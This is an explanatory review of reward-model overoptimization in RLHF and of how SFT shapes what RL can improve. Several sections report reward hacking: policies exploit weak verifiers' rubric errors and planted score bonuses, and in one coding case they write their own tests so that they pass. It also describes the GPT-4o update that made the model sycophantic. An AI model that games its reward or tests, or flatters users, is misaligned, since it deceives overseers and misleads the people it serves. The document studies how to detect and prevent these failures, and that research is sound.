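Both curves start at zero, the average gold score of the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization lowers it. This $\beta$ isn't the KL coefficient. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the RL curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, best-of-$n$ would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

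The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data with up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula can't be exactly right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. The gold model also has faults, and the experiment can't detect overoptimization caused by a gap between the labels and what people want.

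Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data generally helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

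*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in RL also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

The original study found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

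$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. On this rule, a developer with more data can let the policy move further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

They tested the data part of the rule, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. But for the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well (99.0% against 99.2% with noiseless labels). The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise to new responses. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool, so nobody has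 yet tested the rule on a policy trained with RL.

### More accurate verifiers still help

If errors at the top of the scale cause overoptimization, reducing errors should delay it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, and a language model called the verifier checked each response against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the responses but did not influence training.

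Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

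At each checkpoint, the researchers also measured the share of the policy's newly gained credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Agreement of 83% before training was therefore a poor guide to the reliability of newly gained credits, because training had steered the policy towards the verifier's mistakes. The most common mistake was giving full credit to a response that contained only one of the two things a criterion required.

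The comparison uses two verifiers that differ in more than accuracy, with one training run per setting. Still, the more accurate verifier led to a better policy by the end of training, whereas Razin and colleagues' correlations are for the gain after a single pass over the prompts. Reward variance matters most early in training, and reward errors matter more as training continues and the policy learns to exploit them.

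Even the strong verifier didn't prevent all reward hacking. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. After training, responses were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less often correct. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content, so even a verifier that applied the rubrics perfectly would have rewarded long answers.

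### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented production case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

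The ratings were somewhat informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so part of the error in their ratings consistently favours those answers, and training can exploit it.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing its faults. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the evaluation and A/B results. It has since added a sycophancy test and now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

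This case fits the pattern of overoptimization but doesn't measure it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and published no runs that separate their effects.

### Early warning

The reward itself gives little warning. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the weak verifier's reward was still rising near the end of training, long after the panel's had peaked. Paying three frontier models to check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They generated responses with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then computed

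$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, given either the prompt alone or the prompt with the rubric. The value is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to answer without the rubric much as it would with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose it as a signal for when to stop. It can't reveal faults in the rubric, because the rubric is its standard of comparison.

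Another approach is to plant a known fault in the reward and see whether the policy exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at about step 116 for favoured words, 301 for a favoured format and 478 for self-praise. It tended to start sooner when the feature had appeared more often in successful responses early in training. A policy may therefore first exploit the biases that are hardest to separate from good work.

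*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict reward hacking before training begins. It studies programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one task, a policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function and making it pass. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole.

SimHack is a small simulator that leaves out the language model. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other response. At each step it draws simulated responses, rewards them as GRPO would and updates the probabilities. It also updates those for other prompts, because a hack learned on one problem can spread to the rest. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter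 model under eight new training recipes.

The typical error in the predicted median onset was 11.3%, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. How often a policy hacked before training predicted onset poorly, since some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. Hacking came sooner with more responses per prompt and when easy problems came first, possibly because honest solutions had fewer chances to earn reward on the later, harder problems.

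The researchers then designed new orderings of the training problems and used the simulator to choose four. In real runs with these four, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the share of correct, honest solutions before hacking began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Deng and colleagues could do this because they knew the loopholes in advance and had a program to detect when the model used them. A developer training against a learned reward model usually has neither advantage, and would first need another way to recognise hacking in the reference runs.

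## What happens when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data?

A reward model usually becomes less accurate on responses unlike those in its training data, and its confidence may not drop. RL tends to produce such responses because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores higher than before. The standard remedy is to label the new responses and retrain the reward model, which works but is slow and expensive.

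### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

Prompts shift when users ask for things the preference data doesn't cover, such as help in another language. Even if the prompts stay the same, any change in the policy shifts the responses.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the two effects separately. They tested a small open reward model on OpenAI's summary comparisons, where the prompt is a text and the responses are two summaries of it. They then machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German:

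| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy, with pairs grouped by confidence. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the texts lowered it by 2.0.

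The small drop in accuracy for prompts isn't necessarily a good sign, because the reward model may have scored the summaries largely on their style. Accuracy fell less than the researchers expected even when they scrambled the texts completely. Translation may also have blurred the differences between the summaries, which would have made the task harder for any reward model.

LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing random words in the responses. When they changed the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original responses. A policy in training normally writes fluent text that differs only somewhat from the reward model's training data, so the overconfidence result is probably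 more relevant to RL.

The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using

$$-\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big)$$

which is high when both responses score low. This separated translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and translated texts from English ones with 0.63. It is poorly suited to RL, however. Training raises the scores, so the formula would treat an overoptimized response as especially familiar.

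The size of a shift away from the training data does not reliably predict how much a reward model's performance will suffer. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested Llama-based reward models on 69 shifts and found that they performed well even on some extreme ones. This was partly because they preferred text to which a language model assigns high probability, which is often a sign of quality. But they often failed when a prompt offered the model $100 for answering incorrectly. Several alternative training techniques did better on average but still performed near or below chance on 6 of 15 shifts.

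### One training run

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked how a policy's responses shifted over a whole training run. They used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model in place of human annotators to relabel existing comparisons. They then trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on those labels. This model compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one. Finally, they trained a policy of the same size against the preference model for 4,000 steps. At each step, the policy generated pairs of responses, the preference model picked the winners, and an update made the winners more probable relative to the losers.

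The researchers checked these picks against the golden model's. The preference model didn't change, but its accuracy fell as the policy trained.

A policy can move very far from its starting point during training. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that in Anthropic's 2022 runs, a response from the trained policy was typically more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as it had been under the starting policy. A 100-token response reaches that factor if each token becomes only 1.28 times as probable. Preference data sampled from the starting policy would contain practically none of these exact responses, though it may contain similar ones.

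Accuracy can also fall because the comparisons become harder. Anthropic's final preference model was right on 74% of test comparisons from its early models, 70% from best-of-N sampling and 67% from RL-trained policies. Its training data included all three kinds, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the decline. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes it to good responses being hard to tell apart. The decline that Tang and colleagues measured may have both causes. A developer can tell the two causes apart by retraining the reward model on fresh labels, because any accuracy it regains on the new responses had been lost to the shift.

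The policy can also change the prompts, because its earlier replies in a conversation become part of the next prompt. When Anthropic's preference model scored the later policies' single replies to conversations that other models had written, it considerably overestimated how much crowd workers would like those policies. Its estimates were much closer to the workers' choices when it scored their actual conversations with the policies.

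The policy can move further from the reward model's training data on some topics than on others. In an earlier Anthropic run, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their range. Many policies from this period recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowd workers had chosen the *more* harmful response at each turn to explore the models' weaknesses, so the data contained few sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RL partly solved the problem.

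### Testing on the policy's own responses

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether a developer needs to test a reward model on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit from doing so. But for the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, off-policy accuracy was a poor predictor of on-policy accuracy.

Wen and colleagues flipped different shares of the training labels. This should make a reward model worse on every kind of response, so nearly any test would rank the reward models in roughly the right order. Razin and colleagues instead varied whose responses the training pairs contained, so a reward model could be good on responses from one source and poor on those from another.

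A developer comparing ways to clean one dataset's labels can therefore probably rely on an off-policy test, but one choosing among reward models trained on different datasets should also test them on the policy's own responses. Switching to another public benchmark is unlikely to help, because Malik and colleagues also saw the effect of a mismatch between reward model and policy when they replaced RewardBench 2 with RM-Bench, PPE or the original RewardBench.

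### The labelling cycle

To keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, developers repeat four steps:

1. They sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Annotators compare the responses.
3. They retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
4. They train a policy against the new reward model, then return to the first step.

In 2022, Anthropic trained new preference models and policies roughly once a week instead of continuing to train the old ones. It also showed crowd workers several versions of the policy at once, because RL reduces the variety of a policy's responses.

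They also ran a controlled experiment to check whether the benefit came simply from having more data. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 comparisons from early models, and another on the same number split evenly between early models, best-of-N sampling and RL-trained policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second preference model. However, each policy's RL prompts came from the same comparisons as its preference model's training data, so the difference in prompts may have contributed to the result.

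Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2, starting with public datasets and then using its weekly batches to train five versions of the chat model. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without samples from the latest policy, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning. For the first four versions, Meta only fine-tuned on the responses that the reward model scored highest, and it then added PPO. Meta's reward models improved as the batches accumulated, but the dataset became both larger and fresher, so Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that freshness itself helps.

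### Online and offline training on the same labels

Offline methods, such as ordinary DPO, train on a fixed set of response pairs, while online methods train on new responses from the policy that are judged during training. Tang and colleagues compared the two using the same loss function (IPO, a relative of DPO) and the same original labels. The online method's preference model was also trained on those labels, so it had no extra information about the golden model's preferences.

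At the same KL divergence from the SFT policy, the online policies still generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline than the offline policies did, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and Anthropic's helpfulness data than for Anthropic's harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena. The result is more convincing because the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

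They then tested several explanations:

- **Variety of responses.** They saved everything the online policy had generated, shuffled it and used it for offline training. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data can be slightly out of date.
- **Quality of responses.** Offline training on pairs from the final online policy, which was much better, produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model.
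- **Accuracy on pairs.** When the researchers used the policies themselves to classify the original pairs, the offline ones were right 60% to 70% of the time and the online ones less than half the time. Yet the online policies wrote better responses.
- **Model size.** Policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

What did help offline training was drawing at least one response in each pair from the SFT policy, where training begins.

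A small example shows why fresh samples matter. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.4 each and a poor response C a probability of 0.2, and the only label is that A is better than B. Offline losses such as DPO and IPO depend on the ratio between A and B. Moving A to 0.73 and B to 0.07 makes A about ten times as probable as B and leaves C at 0.20. Moving A to 0.20 and B to 0.02 gives almost the same ratio and loss, but raises C to 0.78. With online training, the policy would soon generate C often, and the preference model could label C as the loser. Tang and colleagues saw the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fall during training, most sharply with the offline method.

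These results came from small models judged by another model, but later experiments support them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) ran five rounds of DPO on summaries, with new responses from the current policy each time. The offline comparison made five passes over the first round's data. It stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass, although its data came from the starting policy. So data that is on-policy at the start of training doesn't stay on-policy for long.

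Dong and colleagues measured the gain on Llama 3 8B. In each of three rounds, the policy answered 20,000 prompts several times, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO. AI judges evaluated the results:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 7.69 |
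| SFT and offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8.17 |
| SFT and three rounds of DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% | 8.46 |

The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the gain required no new human labels, but it depended on which reward model supplied the labels. With UltraRM-13B, which had a stronger bias towards long answers, three rounds gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.7%, below that of offline DPO.

*Tulu 3* (2024) also reports that including the policy's own responses in the preference data gave better DPO results than using only other models' responses. Replacing UltraFeedback with the project's best data mix raised the average score by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers suggest that the larger model gained more because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's responses. The two datasets differ in other ways, so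 this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

### When other models' responses work better

A weak policy may learn more from a stronger model's responses than from its own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT gained more from DPO on pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already well trained, gained more from their own. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9B model's own pairs helped in 10 of 14 settings, while a 3B model's pairs improved it by at most 1.7 points over its baseline, and often not at all.

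The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that it helps mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Dong and colleagues' large gains on chat benchmarks don't fit this finding well.

Training can suffer when every preferred response comes from one model and every rejected response from another, because the policy can reduce its loss by learning to tell the two models apart. *AIR* (2025) suggests this explanation for poor results with such pairs and recommends drawing both preferred and rejected responses from a mix of the two sources. In *3D-Properties* (2024), using existing solutions as the preferred answers and the policy's own answers as the rejected ones gave mathematics scores 3 to 4 points lower than taking both from the policy.

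### Updating the reward model during RL

Some systems from 2026 update the reward model continuously, alongside the policy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, did this for agents that operate a computer, play text-based games or write code. After each attempt at a task, the outcome $O$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model also judges each step $m$ times (three by default), with each verdict $S_j$ being 1 or −1. The policy's reward for the step is

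$$R = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j$$

and each verdict earns the reward model $R \cdot S_j$. If the attempt succeeds and two of three verdicts are positive, $R$ is 1.33. The positive verdicts then earn 1.33 each and the negative one loses 1.33. If the attempt fails but all three verdicts are positive, $R$ is 0. The verdicts can cancel the outcome but never outvote it, which prevents the policy and the reward model from simply reinforcing each other's mistakes.

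| System | Computer tasks | Text games | LiveBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 48.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Reward model updated too | 49.6% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| Task difficulty adjusted too | 52.1% | 60.2% | 43.2% |

Updating the reward model has a small benefit, about 3 more successes out of 230 on the computer tasks. But it improved results on all seven test sets in the paper, including tasks unlike those in training, and the reward model also got better at scoring individual steps.

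*CAFE* (2026) alternates more slowly between RL and preference updates when training agents that search for information. It uses one language model as both agent and critic, and after every 100 RL steps it updates the model on preference pairs drawn from its recent attempts. Systems like these can check whether an answer or a program is right. Tone and tact can't be checked this way, and a reward model trained only on labels it produced itself could drift along with the policy, so preference-based RLHF still needs some outside source of labels.

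### What the alternatives cost

New human labels are the most direct evidence of what people think of the policy's latest responses. *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming. Developers also have to prevent annotation drift, or they may mistake a change in the annotators for a change in the policy.

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. Tulu 3 had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, and a freely downloadable 70-billion-parameter judge was less than a point behind GPT-4o. The choice of judge mattered little on those benchmarks, but the judges may share biases that the benchmarks don't reveal.

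In the Tulu 3 project, a PPO run took about 14 times as much machine time as a DPO run (about 28 hours on two machines versus about 4 hours on one), for similar average scores. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise between online and offline training, in which developers generate a batch of responses from the current policy before DPO and mix it with existing data. This avoids calling a judge throughout training, but the batch becomes outdated as the policy changes.

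Comparing several reward models can reveal when one has become unreliable. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This check needs no new labels, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models share. In their work on Anthropic's noisy labels, Wang and colleagues tried to adapt the reward model instead. They used meta-learning to train it to distinguish between the new policy's responses while learning preferences only from the old data, and they report consistent improvement over three to four rounds.

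A stronger KL penalty is the easiest option. Anthropic's coefficient was only 0.001, so a KL divergence of 25 reduced the policy's reward by 0.025 points. InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 would have reduced it by half a point. But Anthropic found that the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so limiting the divergence to a quarter of its value would roughly halve the gain in score. The penalty also adds no information about the responses the policy would otherwise have reached.

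A reasonable compromise is to use AI labels for most of the training data and reserve human labels for regular checks on the current policy's responses. With 500 fresh pairs, a developer can measure the reward model's accuracy to within about four percentage points and collect more human labels if the accuracy has fallen.

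## How does the SFT data limit or help what RL can improve?

RL can reinforce only the responses that the policy generates, and SFT strongly affects which ones those are. A good response doesn't have to appear in the SFT data, because the model may have learned to produce it in pretraining. But if the SFT model almost never produces it, RL is unlikely to find it, and even if it does, a strong KL penalty would keep the response rare.

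### The best policy under a KL penalty

The derivation of DPO starts from the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Written out in full, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the objective for one prompt as

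$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They point out that even with a perfectly accurate reward, the penalty would be needed to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single response.

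Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, one response has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. The good response's odds then rise by a factor of $e^{1/0.2}$, or about 148. If its SFT probability was 0.001, it rises to about 0.13. If it was 0.000001, it rises only to about 0.00015. The first probability stops at 0.13 because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average reward. At a probability of 0.5, for example, the average reward would be 0.50 and the penalty 0.55.

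A weaker penalty allows much larger changes:

| SFT probability | Best policy, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.96 | almost 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 0.998 |

A developer can also make the newly trained policy the reference and train again. Each full round at $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the odds by 148, so a response that starts with a probability of 0.000001 reaches 0.02 after two rounds and 0.77 after three.

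Real training may never reach these values, because the policy has to generate a response before RL can reward it. InstructGPT's RL stage generated 256,000 responses. A useful behaviour that the SFT model showed once in every thousand responses would appear about 256 times in a sample of that size. If the model showed it once in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 23%. A longer run makes a first success more likely, and a weak penalty lets RL make the behaviour more common after that. Many reasoning runs omit the penalty, which leaves sampling as the main limit.

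### How rare is too rare?

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates. One reward was positive only if the response contained the exact line. The other gave partial credit, according to how many single-character edits would turn the response into the line. The researchers checked 10,000 responses from each model before and after RL:

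| Unmodified model | Before RL | After RL, exact match | After RL, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When SFT before RL raised the line's probability to between 8% and 43%, all four models produced it in over 92% of responses after RL with the exact-match reward. When SFT suppressed the line, no model learned it during RL with either reward.

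The same pattern appeared on a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before RL, 10.2% after RL with a reward for the right answer only, and 92.2% when a judge also gave credit for five intermediate steps. A similar starting rate was enough for the film line without partial credit, so there is no universal threshold. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem and chose the steps specifically for it, so the result shows that partial credit helps a policy find an answer but doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics.

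Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model hardly ever shows. Their results support this when the starting model shows the behaviour around half a percent of the time, but none of the models that started at zero learned the target. The model that SFT had trained away from the right AIME answer came closest. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without that answer.

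### What the SFT examples need to teach

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, varied the strategies in the SFT data. They invented an arithmetic with eleven numbers, relabelled with arbitrary symbols so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct couldn't rely on its pretraining. Half of the problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind, or backwards, which suits the second.

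Three SFT sets contained only forward solutions, only backward solutions, or a random mixture of the two. All the SFT problems had two to five steps, and all three models solved about 80% of such problems after SFT. The researchers then ran RL with a reward for correct answers and tested the models on problems with six to nine steps:

| Strategies in the SFT data | After SFT | After RL on 2 to 5 steps | After RL on 6 to 9 steps |
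|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps of RL, the mixed model had learned which strategy to use for each kind of problem, and this accounted for most of its gain. The model then became more reliable at carrying out each strategy. The forward-only model never learned to work backwards. Its accuracy on problems whose answer is the starting number was 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after, hardly better than guessing among eleven answers.

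RL on easy problems taught the mixed model to choose between strategies, but didn't help the other two models. RL taught the model to chain several problems together only when the SFT data already contained chains of two, and the skill then extended to chains of three to five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which RL did teach models to combine skills they already had. They also acknowledge that new abilities appear to emerge in ProRL, a 2025 project that continued RL on challenging problems, and consider how this happens to be perhaps the most important open question.

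A model has much less to learn from SFT when pretraining has already covered the task. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B on school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They made 361 versions of the SFT data, most of them with deliberate mistakes such as multiplying instead of dividing. When every example contained a mistake, the SFT models solved an average of 13.8% of test problems within two attempts, compared with 43.6% for the model trained on correct solutions. After GRPO, both figures were about 60%.

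Without SFT, GRPO reached only 35%, and the model's reasoning was badly formatted. SFT on eight three-line examples of adding numbers was enough to fix this. After GRPO, the model reached 60.9% when the sums in the examples were right and 69.3% when they were wrong. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training data, so the gap probably comes from variation between small SFT sets or between runs.

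Misra and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches the form of an answer and RL teaches the reasoning. That fits GSM8K, where the base model already solved 22% of problems on the first attempt, but not the invented arithmetic, where the model depended on SFT for its strategies. RL could correct the false solutions only because a program checked the answers. A reward model that scored confident wrong answers highly might reinforce the mistakes instead.

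### Choosing an SFT checkpoint

The forward-only model in the arithmetic experiment scored highest on hard problems before RL, but the mixed model scored far higher after it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues found similar reversals in ordinary mathematics training in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked solutions and then with GRPO, and averaged the results over seven mathematics tests.

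Two ways of raising the SFT score led to worse final results. Training on the shortest solutions raised the score quickly, but the model ended up scoring well below one trained on a random selection. Training Mistral NeMo 12B on the same examples for eight epochs (passes over the data) instead of two also raised its SFT score, but gave a worse result after RL. Some repetition did help, though. In most experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

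The usual SFT score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Kang and colleagues compared it with pass@64, the share it solves at least once in 64 attempts. If a developer generates $n$ responses to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate of pass@$k$ for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the better pass@1, 50% against 30%, but its pass@64 is still 50%, while the second's is almost 100%. RL starting from the second checkpoint can reward correct answers on every problem, but RL starting from the first gets no learning signal on the half it never solves.

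The other measure was the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model begins to memorise its training data. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the SFT models matched the ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Measure after SFT | Llama 3 8B, different training settings | Mistral NeMo 12B, different training settings | Llama 3 8B, different datasets | Mistral NeMo 12B, different datasets |
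|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |

Losses on different datasets aren't comparable because some datasets are harder to predict. Pass@64 therefore has wider uses, but it takes many more responses to measure. Both measures are better at ranking models than at predicting their exact scores. Across Mistral models trained with different settings, a prediction based on pass@64 explained 57% of the variation in the final result, and one based on the loss explained 79%, with large uncertainties.

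These figures leave out Qwen3-4B, which didn't follow the pattern. Adding SFT examples greatly improved its SFT score but made almost no difference after RL, and extra epochs made the final model worse. Pass@k can fail in other settings too. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT loss functions on logic puzzles and found that pass@k at large $k$ didn't always rank them correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss function with the best SFT score led to the worst model after RL. That loss trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability, which may have left RL less variety to work with.

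A late SFT checkpoint can also create a more technical problem for RL. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@1 after 16 epochs of SFT than after 8, but RL failed from the later checkpoint. The training software and the software that generated the responses calculated different probabilities for the same tokens, and the difference was about five times as large at the later checkpoint as at the earlier one. RL uses these probabilities to decide how far to change the policy.

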